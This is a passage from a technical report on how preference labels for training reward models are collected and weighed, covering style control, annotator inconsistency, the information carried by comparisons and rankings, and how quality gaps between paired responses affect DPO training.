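$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\, z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their responses, and $\gamma$ is the value voters appear to place on that difference. For length, LMSYS divided the difference by the combined length of both responses, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

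In the earlier example, model A beat model B 75% of the time, a lead of 1.10. LMSYS estimated $\gamma$ for length at about 0.25. If model A's responses were always longer by one unit of $z$, style control would subtract 0.25 and leave a lead of 0.85. Model A's expected win rate between responses of equal length would then be 70%.

Comparing these two models alone could not have produced the 0.25 estimate. If model A's responses are always one unit longer, a lead of 0.85 plus 0.25 for length fits the votes exactly as well as a lead of 1.10 with no effect of length. Estimating the effect of length requires responses whose length varies from prompt to prompt, or a pool in which some strong models are brief and some weak ones are long-winded. The estimate for one feature also depends on which others are included. In LMSYS's figures, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out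 and 0.031 when it was included.

Style control also attributes the effects of anything associated with length to length itself. LMSYS gives the example of a response that explains each step of a reasoning problem. The explanation makes the response longer but may also make it more accurate, so the adjustment can remove credit that the model deserves. Qualities that nobody has measured still count toward the model's estimated strength. Before Arena added tone to the adjustment, for instance, a model with a cheerful tone kept any advantage that tone gave it.

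To test whether style control brings rankings closer to ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. These results don't support the idea that the adjusted ranking is a purer measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and note that separating bias from quality would require an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

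Style control was designed to correct rankings and doesn't change individual labels. A reward model trained on the same votes therefore gets no correction for preferences for length and bold text unless the developer also changes its training. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as penalising length in the training objective or separating length from quality inside the reward model. With these methods, it is still difficult to decide how much of the length was useful.

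### Whether the label records a settled preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators always have a preference to explain. It draws on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. He found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes.

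In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Someone choosing between the two sleep answers may never have thought about how long such advice should be. If the headings catch their eye, they may choose the organised answer, and on another day they may choose the one short enough to finish. Both choices reflect something real about the person, but not a stable preference that a reward model could learn.

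Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM. They found 683 cases where the same participant had rated very similar prompts and responses, and in 136 of them (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

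They classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only cases already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also required judgment about whether a greeting, for example, could support a stable opinion.

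Some of the changes may also come from PRISM's design. Participants rated a first response alongside up to three others from randomly selected models, so the same greeting may have appeared next to different responses. A participant with stable preferences could give it 100 beside three clumsy replies and 50 beside three better ones. People may also use a slider differently from day to day and still rank the responses in the same order. Repeating identical comparisons would better test whether choices are stable.

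A second dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful prompts are. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. Inconsistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts results in a particular direction. The rating scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

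One could reply that the standard statistics already handle unstable choices, since the Bradley-Terry model can represent someone choosing a response 75% of the time as a moderate preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable for constructed preferences. But they object that a near-even split can also mean that the person has no view, or that the choice depended on wording or position. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. No one yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

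Other evidence suggests that votes are not random. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on models that search the web, three experts reviewed 100 comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The disagreements could reflect mistakes, weak preferences or differences in what people wanted.

### How a third response can change a choice

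When annotators see more than two candidates, their choice between any two may depend on the others. One example from consumer research is the decoy effect, in which people are more likely to choose an option when they also see one that is similar but clearly worse. In the sleep example, annotators might also see a response C that has B's headings and lists but is repetitive and disorganised. C is worse than B in every respect, but it is still more detailed than A. The easy comparison with C can make B look better than A overall.

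The compromise effect makes a middle option more attractive. If the third response is instead a three-page guide to sleep, B becomes the middle option in length, between A's one sentence and the guide, and some people who would have chosen A may choose B.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent either effect, because the odds between A and B depend only on their own scores. Suppose annotators split evenly when they see only A and B. If C is added and gets 5% of the choices, the usual extension of the model to larger sets predicts 47.5% each for A and B. With a decoy effect, B might get 55% and A 40%. A reward model trained on those choices would score B 0.32 higher than A, even though the same annotators showed no overall preference when they saw only those two.

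The classic experiments on both effects used consumer products, typically described by a few attributes such as price and quality. Model responses are harder to compare because annotators have to read them before they can notice that one is worse in every respect. Ghafouri and colleagues mention research on the influence of irrelevant alternatives, but their experiments don't vary which responses appear together, so they don't show how strong the effects are for model responses. A direct test would show some annotators only responses A and B, and others A, B and C.

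A candidate pool could contain decoys by accident. IndoPref included both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and annotators saw all five responses together. If the smaller model wrote in a similar style but less well, its responses may have made GPT-4o's look better than they would have in a direct comparison with an unrelated model's. Showing responses in pairs removes any third response from the screen, though annotators may still remember ones they read earlier.

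### Getting more information from each comparison

Graded labels help distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, but they don't show the reason for a preference. An option to express no preference also gives people without an opinion an honest answer. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey results change dramatically when respondents can say "I don't know".

Separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and clarity give a better indication of why an annotator preferred a response. If an annotator prefers B but rates A higher for accuracy and B higher for clarity, a developer can see that the annotator chose the response they judged less accurate. The ratings may still influence each other, since someone who likes a response may rate it higher on every criterion. Annotators can also understand the criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative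 to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not expose the problem.

Written reasons, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, can show these differences in interpretation, as well as whether an annotator noticed a factual error or misunderstood the prompt. They are weaker evidence of what caused the choice, because people can construct a plausible reason after choosing, just as they can construct the preference itself.

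Matched pairs provide the most direct evidence of what causes people's preferences. A researcher takes one response, changes a single feature and asks people to compare the two versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this approach to compare people with preference models, which predict human choices. In one kind of pair, redundant phrases were added to a concise answer. Across all the features, the models' predictions conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. People therefore gave some of these features less weight than the models had learned to give them from ordinary comparisons, or had the opposite preference.

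Matched pairs can also go into the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added pairs with the altered response marked as worse. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers so that one important quality, such as factual accuracy, changes. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand which features should matter. An automatic rewrite may also change more than intended, and padding an answer with empty phrases is different from lengthening it with useful detail.

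Ties can serve a similar purpose. If two responses differ greatly in formatting and people value them equally, the tie is evidence that the formatting matters little to them, or that another difference offsets it. *Selective Tie Learning* chooses ties for training by estimating how much each one would reduce a model's reliance on misleading features. Forcing a choice or dropping ties before training loses this information.

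A developer can also choose the pool so that one kind of difference is small. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected responses to 10,402 open-ended prompts from eight strong models. They wanted the responses to appeal to different tastes but vary little in length, harmful content or obvious helpfulness. They simulated users by combining the scores of ten reward models in different proportions. A majority of these users preferred the same response for only about half of the prompts. No people made these choices, and reward models can share the biases described above. The design makes a preference less likely to reflect an obvious difference in quality, but the eight models still have their own recognisable styles.

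## How much information can one comparison or ranking carry?

A label comparing two nearly identical answers about sleep may cost as much as a label comparing two very different ones, but a reward model learns much less from it. Developers can estimate this difference before paying for either label.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, so a choice between two candidates can never supply more than one bit. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, define the value of a label as the amount by which it reduces entropy on average:

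$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{unknown}) - \text{average of } H(\text{unknown} \mid \text{label})$$

$H$ is the entropy, and the average covers every label the annotator might give, weighted by its probability.

To use the formula, someone must first specify the unknown. It could be which of two models is stronger, how much people value detail, or which response to one prompt is best, and a comparison that helps with one of these may be useless for another. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that, in an extreme case, data can provide unlimited information about a model's parameters but almost none about the predictions it has to make. They also found that a method that selected examples to learn about the parameters became less accurate as the pool of unlabelled examples grew, because larger pools contained more obscure examples. They weren't working with preference data, but the developer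 of a medical assistant could make the same mistake by collecting comparisons of poems, which may do little to predict which medical answers people prefer.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. Classical estimation uses votes to estimate one strength for each competitor, which is how Arena ranks models. Bradley-Terry regression calculates a response's score from its features and estimates the weights on those features. Reward models use regression because they have to score responses that no annotator has seen.

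### The relative strength of two models

Let $d$ be the difference in strength between models A and B, so that A wins a vote with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Votes can pin down $d$ only if a small change in $d$ would make the results noticeably more or less probable. The slope of the log probability measures this. It is $1-p$ when A wins and $-p$ when B wins. Fisher information, the standard measure in statistics, is the average of the squared slope:

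$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The information from one comparison is largest when the two models are evenly matched, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.19 when one model wins 75% of the time, 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare a very unequal pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

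Information from separate comparisons adds up. The curvature of the log probability is the same whichever side wins, so a developer can calculate a comparison's contribution from $p$ before seeing the result (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, 2026). With many votes, the typical error in the estimate of $d$ is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore takes 400 votes for an even match, about 530 at a 75% win rate and about 10,000 at 99%.

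When two models are that far apart in strength, comparing each with a third model halfway between them measures the gap with fewer votes. Each vote then gives about twice as much information about the gap, even though the votes are split between two comparisons. This works only if differences in strength add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Even matches are best for estimating the difference in strength, $d$, but worst for estimating the win rate itself. With 100 votes, the typical error in the win rate is 5 percentage points at 50%, but only about 2 at 95%. Near 95%, however, even that small error corresponds to a wide range of possible values of $d$.

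### The weight of a feature

A reward model needs to know how much a feature matters. Take a simple one that scores responses by a single feature, say the amount of practical detail, with an unknown weight $w$. If two candidates differ by $x$ in detail, their scores differ by $d = wx$. Changing $w$ by a small amount changes $d$ by $x$ times as much, so each slope in the earlier calculation gets multiplied by $x$ and each squared slope by $x^2$:

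$$I(w) = x^2 \, p(1-p)$$

A larger difference in detail increases $x^2$ in this formula, but it also makes the choice more predictable, which reduces $p(1-p)$. The results below use a true weight of 1.

| Difference in detail | Expected win rate of the more detailed response | Information per label | Labels needed for a typical error of 0.1 in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 10,100 |
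| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 600 |

Labels on near-duplicates carry almost no information about the weight, even though they are the hardest to predict. One label at a difference of 2.4 carries as much information as 44 labels at 0.2. If the true weight were 1.5 instead of 1, the more detailed response's expected win rate at 0.2 would rise only from 55% to 57%, and detecting this would take thousands of labels. At 2.4 it would rise from 92% to 97%, so the less detailed response would win about a third as often. At 5, the less detailed response hardly ever wins under either weight.

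Information per label peaks near a 92% win rate for any weight other than zero, but the difference in detail that produces this win rate depends on the weight. A developer has to guess the weight before choosing pairs, usually from the current reward model's estimate, and a bad guess can greatly reduce the information each label carries. If the developer assumes a weight of 1 and picks pairs that differ by 2.4, but the true weight is 3, each label carries about 0.004 units of information. A label on the best pairs, which differ by 0.8, would have carried about 0.049.

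Careless annotators also reduce the information in a comparison, especially when the candidates are very unequal. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people almost never choose the much worse candidate. If annotators instead click at random in 5% of comparisons, the information at a difference of 5 falls from 0.166 to 0.033. Genuine upsets make up only about 0.7% of choices there, and random clicks add another 2.5%, so most upsets are random and reveal nothing about the weight. At a difference of 2.4, the information falls less, from 0.439 to 0.324, and the most informative difference drops to about 2.1. The 92% figure is therefore more useful as a reason to avoid near-duplicates than as a precise target.

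Actual reward models combine thousands of features. Shen and colleagues apply the same formula to the features that feed a reward model's final layer, where the score is a weighted sum:

$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top}$$

Here $x_i$ lists the differences between the two candidates of pair $i$ on every feature, and the result is a matrix, or table of numbers. Shen and colleagues choose pairs that make its determinant as large as possible, a rule called D-optimality. The determinant is zero when the data leave some combination of weights completely undetermined, as happens when two features always occur together (see the previous section). The rule avoids this by favouring pairs that differ in directions the data haven't covered.

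Not every selection method follows this rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs with a large predicted quality gap. The next section describes how such rules perform.

The value of a pair also depends on what the developer already knows. With plenty of data, uncertainty about a weight roughly follows a bell curve whose variance is 1 divided by the total information. Adding 0.439 to a total information of 1 removes about 0.26 bits of uncertainty, if the bell curve is a fair approximation with so little data. Adding it to a total of 100 removes about 0.003 bits.

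### Uncertainty in the learner and inconsistency in the annotator

A developer may be unable to predict a label for two quite different reasons. The learner, here the reward model, may not yet know what the annotator likes. Or the annotator may have no clear preference, in which case even a perfect model of that person would predict a coin toss. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote the expected gain so that the two appear separately:

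$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{label}) - \text{average of } H(\text{label} \mid \text{unknown})$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the exact value of the unknown were given, averaged over the values still possible under the learner's model.

Suppose a developer thinks an annotator is equally likely to prefer short or detailed answers. Given the two sleep responses from the start of this report, an annotator who prefers short answers would choose A 95% of the time, and one who prefers detail would choose B 95% of the time. The developer therefore gives each response a 50% chance of being chosen, which is one bit of uncertainty. The annotator's inconsistency accounts for 0.29 bits of that, so the comparison is expected to provide 0.71 bits of information about which kind of answer the annotator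 prefers. If the candidates are near-duplicates, both kinds of annotator choose at random, and the expected gain is 1 minus 1, or zero. If one candidate is gibberish, both kinds reject it 95% of the time, and the expected gain is 0.29 minus 0.29, or zero.

A rule that picks the pair with the least predictable label can't distinguish the sleep pair from the near-duplicates, because the developer's prediction is 50% for both. Houlsby and colleagues point out that such rules can keep selecting the noisiest cases. Their method looks for questions on which plausible versions of the learner make confident but conflicting predictions. They extended it to pairwise preferences by treating each pair as a single item whose label depends on the difference between two hidden scores. The method can also ignore unknowns that don't matter to the developer. For example, a developer who wants to estimate the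 weight on accuracy, but has to allow for an effect of length, can average over the possible effects of length and choose pairs only for what they reveal about the weight on accuracy.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) identifies the same problem in robotics. A household robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, could ask whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but people can't tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, favoured such questions because it scored them only on how evenly the robot's predictions were split. The paper proves that two identical options get the best possible score under volume removal, whereas they get the worst under the expected gain.

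They then tested both rules with human participants. Fifteen people judged the movements of a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen for expected gain easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those answers. In separate tests with simulated users, an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers under both rules.

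The study was small, and participants had first ranked the features that mattered to them, which was meant to make them more consistent than typical annotators. Watching two short movements is also quicker than checking two long answers for errors. The method also needs a good model of human choice. If people find a pair harder to compare than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, perhaps because both answers are long and technical, the calculation will overestimate how much information the comparison provides.

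An even split between two responses can also come from consistent annotators with opposite tastes. A single reward model learns little from such pairs, but a developer who wants to know how much tastes vary should collect them, ideally with several labels from each annotator.

### How much a ranking adds

An annotator who ranks four candidates from best to worst compares six pairs, and one who ranks nine compares 36. The number of pairs grows faster than the information, because many combinations of pairwise results are impossible in a ranking. Four candidates have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six independent pairwise choices. For nine candidates, the maximum is $\log_2(9!)$, or about 18.5 bits, compared with 36 bits for independent choices.

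Some of the pairwise labels from a ranking follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the label "A over C" adds no information. A single mistake can also make several labels wrong. If an annotator misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, all eight labels comparing it with the others are wrong. Eight different people each making one of those comparisons would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

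When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, mainly to speed up collection (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs of responses.

When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning details of the training examples that didn't help with new ones. In a set of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so training could update the model on the same text up to eight times. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in one training step and averaging their penalties. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each of the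 nine responses once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs.

Batching prevents repeated updates on the same response, but the pairs still aren't independent, because one misread response in a ranking of nine affects eight labels in the batch. Averaging also gives every prompt the same total influence, so a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four, although it can carry four times as much information. The 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook includes both this kind of balancing and training on whole rankings among the variants of reward modelling.

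Developers can train on a whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best candidate, then the best of those left, and so on. If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, the chance of picking the highest first is 67%, and the chance of then picking the middle one is 73%. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance of the full ranking. Treating the three pairs as independent would assign 13% of the probability to circular results, which a ranking can't produce. Like Bradley-Terry, the model can't represent decoy effects.

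*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. It proves that, under these assumptions, training on whole rankings and training on the split pairs, as OpenAI did, both lead to the correct weights as the data grow. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving it takes four times as many rankings, and splitting the same rankings into more pairs doesn't produce that improvement.

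They also proved that using whole rankings is more efficient once there is enough data, but not that the advantage is large for a dataset of ordinary size. For smaller datasets, their guarantee for whole rankings is weaker because it gets worse as the sets get larger, though they suspect this is only because their proof is loose. The main analysis also leaves out the fact that real reward models learn their features during training.

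They also studied a policy that simply chooses the response with the highest estimated score. In a case they constructed with four possible responses, this policy stays worse than the best one by a fixed amount, however many comparisons the developer collects. One of the responses rarely appeared in the data, so its estimated score could be too high by chance. A cautious estimate, which lowers the scores of responses that the data cover poorly, avoids this failure. For training a policy, then, the total amount of information matters less than whether it covers the responses the policy might choose.

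### Whether a ranking is worth the effort

Rankings save reading time, because the annotator reads each response once and uses it in several comparisons.

| Candidates ranked | Pairs | Maximum information in bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Rankings save less effort on judging. An annotator who sorts nine candidates two at a time may need 19 or more comparisons, each yielding at most one bit of information.

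The maximums also assume that the annotator is perfectly consistent and that the developer knows nothing about the order beforehand. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all their pairs were equally hard, each contractor picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, and one label carried only about 0.36 bits of information about which response was more popular.

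The bits in the table measure uncertainty about the order of the candidates, but the developer may instead want to estimate a weight, such as the weight on detail. Suppose four candidates have detail levels of 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, and the true weight is again 1. Adding up the six pairs as if they were independent gives 1.57 units of Fisher information, but under the Plackett-Luce model the ranking carries only 1.12. If the annotator instead read four responses as two separate pairs, each with the most informative difference of 2.4, the total would be 0.88. The ranking therefore gives about a quarter more information than the two pairs, much less than the threefold gain one would expect from counting pairs.

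That advantage could disappear if ranking makes people less careful. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small sets because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommended maximum of seven. OpenAI's largest sets exceeded this. Someone ranking nine long answers may know which is best and which is worst but order the middle ones almost at random. A developer can test for this by asking people to rank the same set again later, or by checking whether their rankings predict which response they choose when shown only two from the set.

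Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from each question's expected information gain and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. The penalty could be based on the annotator's time or the number of similar questions they have already answered. The developer still has to decide how many minutes one bit is worth, which depends on the pay rate and how the labels will be used.

A long ranking also covers only one prompt. In the time it takes to read nine answers about sleep, someone could read two answers to each of four different questions. The ranking is the better use of that time if the goal is to find the best answer about sleep. But a reward model has to score responses to all kinds of questions, and comparisons across four prompts are more likely to show whether people also prefer detailed answers on other topics.

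## Does a larger quality gap between candidates make better training data?

A large quality gap makes a label more reliable but also more predictable. Under the formulas in the previous section, the best training pairs fall somewhere between those with an obvious winner and those with nearly identical responses.

In most experiments that trained models on pairs with different quality gaps, pairs with very small gaps made poor data for DPO. The results differ on how large the gap should be and on whether its size matters as much as the quality of the preferred response.

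### How reliable people's choices are on close pairs

In 2023, Meta tested its two Llama 2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on human choices that were not in their training data. Annotators had marked how strongly they preferred the response they chose, so Meta could compare the models' accuracy on clear and close pairs. The table gives the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness data and the safety model's accuracy on safety data.

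| Strength of the human preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

On the closest pairs, both reward models did little better than chance. The annotators may have chosen almost at random, or they may have noticed subtle differences that the models missed. Meta also found that annotators agreed with each other more on clearly different responses, so the labels account for at least part of the models' low accuracy on close pairs.

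Meta also used the strength ratings in training, changing the penalty so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by a wider margin. With a margin of 1, for example, a one-point lead incurs a penalty of 0.69 instead of the usual 0.31, so training pushes the two scores further apart. This improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, mainly on pairs that were easier to tell apart.

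Asking people to repeat a comparison is a direct way to measure how reliable their choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 51 times (68%). They chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had originally called it much better, and in 17 of 29 cases (59%) when they had called it slightly better.

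The numbers are small enough that the difference between 74% and 59% could be chance. Random answers would have matched less than half the time, because people could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as not repeating their choice. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, one written with access to personal details about the participant and one without. People may be more consistent when comparing responses from different models.

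The responses in each pair were visibly different, though, because the researchers had an AI model screen 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 in which the personal details made the most difference to the content. People still changed their minds in about a third of comparisons. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

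These two sets of results use human labels. The main training experiments on gap size instead used AI judges, reward models or the size of the model that wrote each response. They therefore show more about how a gap affects training than about the effect of mistakes made by human labelers.

### Learning from two weak responses

A preferred response doesn't have to be good for a model to learn from it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this using the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. They took a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 headings and trained copies of it on responses with only two or three.

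| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

Imitation training made the model's output more like the examples. DPO instead trained it to use more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. Going beyond the data in this way can also improve a model. A small but consistent preference for longer answers could have a similar effect to the preference for headings if nothing in the data opposed it.

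Geng and colleagues tested the idea on general ability using Tulu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. Tulu 3's developers had built their preference data from the responses of strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts but took every preferred response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's response was better.

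The 8-billion-parameter Tulu model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training. DPO raised this to 63.4 with the cheap pairs and 63.0 with the original data. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o had rated the preferred responses at 3.98 on average in the cheap data and 4.44 in the original data. The higher-rated preferred responses therefore brought no visible advantage here.

However, the 3-billion-parameter model was weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, about twice the Tulu model's 31.2, so some of the improvement may have come from a teacher that was better at mathematics. A second dataset, built from Llama models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, gives cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger Llama model scored 75.7 and the Tulu model scored 76.0 before training. After training, the Tulu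 model scored 81.5, higher than either Llama model.

In another test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2. These changes are small, but they suggest that the improvement depended on which responses were labeled as preferred and didn't come from DPO in general.

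#### Why the difference can be right when both sources are wrong

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a much simpler learner, a program that sorts points into two classes. Each program, whether student or teacher, has a direction it uses to sort points. Its accuracy depends only on how closely that direction matches the true one, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Call this value $\alpha_c$ for the teacher whose labels the student should prefer and $\alpha_r$ for the worse teacher. Training moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the second, and the useful part of that movement is proportional to

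$$\alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

The difference between the two teachers' values is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, even if both are worse than the student. For example, the difference is 0.2 whether the values are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.7.

Both teachers also make errors that push the student in irrelevant directions. In a problem with many dimensions, these errors rarely line up with the student's own mistakes, so for most pairs of teachers a moderate amount of training helps. With too much training, the student learns the teachers' errors too. A language model is far more complicated than the student in this proof, so the proof explains how delta learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

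#### Where larger gaps stop helping

Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap needs to be by pairing seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The Tulu model improved more as the average score gap grew to about 0.55, and after that the results levelled off.

Three datasets didn't fit the pattern. Pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models helped less than expected for their quality gap, probably because the preferred responses were much worse than the Tulu model's own. Pairs of responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the Tulu model worse. During training, it became less likely to write either response. When both responses are much better than what a model can write, lowering the probability of the rejected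 one may teach it to avoid good answers.

Geng and colleagues compared the best result for each source of preferred responses and found that better sources helped less once the source was about as good as the model being trained. Models trained only to imitate the responses kept improving as the source improved. Even so, DPO with preferred responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat imitation of the 72-billion-parameter model.

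Labelling the larger model's response as the better one worked surprisingly well. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, and training on them gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 when GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. DPO evidently tolerated a fair number of wrong labels as long as most were right.

### Choosing pairs from 30 models

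Using the same two models for every prompt gives a large quality gap on average, but the gap varies by prompt. A developer can instead collect many responses to each prompt and choose a pair from them. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing the pair, using about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and a pool of 30 open models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.

Their system works in batches of 64 prompts. All 30 models answer each prompt, and a small reward model predicts a score and an uncertainty range for each response. The range comes from 20 slightly different scoring layers, which disagree more when the data are less informative. A selection rule then picks two responses, an AI judge (a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters) scores them, and the reward model trains on the result before the next batch.

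Five of the rules show the main differences:

- **Random** picks any two responses.
- **InfoMax** picks the pair for which the predicted chance of winning is most uncertain.
- **DeltaQwen** always prefers the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to the 0.6-billion-parameter one, as in Geng and colleagues' method, and needs no judge.
- **DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each response from within its range of uncertainty and picks the response with the highest. It then draws again and picks the lowest.
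- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair that would have the largest gap if one response deserved the top of its range and the other the bottom.

Melikidze and colleagues used each finished dataset to train the same Tulu model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. They tested the Tulu model on four benchmarks and the reward model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones. The last two columns give the improvement over the untrained model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

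| Rule | Average score of preferred response (1 to 5) | Average gap | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 1.0 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 0.5 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.6 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DPO worked far better with pairs chosen by the three large-gap rules than with random pairs. DeltaQwen's preferred responses were hardly better than those from random selection (4.55 and 4.52), but the gain was three times as large. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better model than 60,000 random ones.

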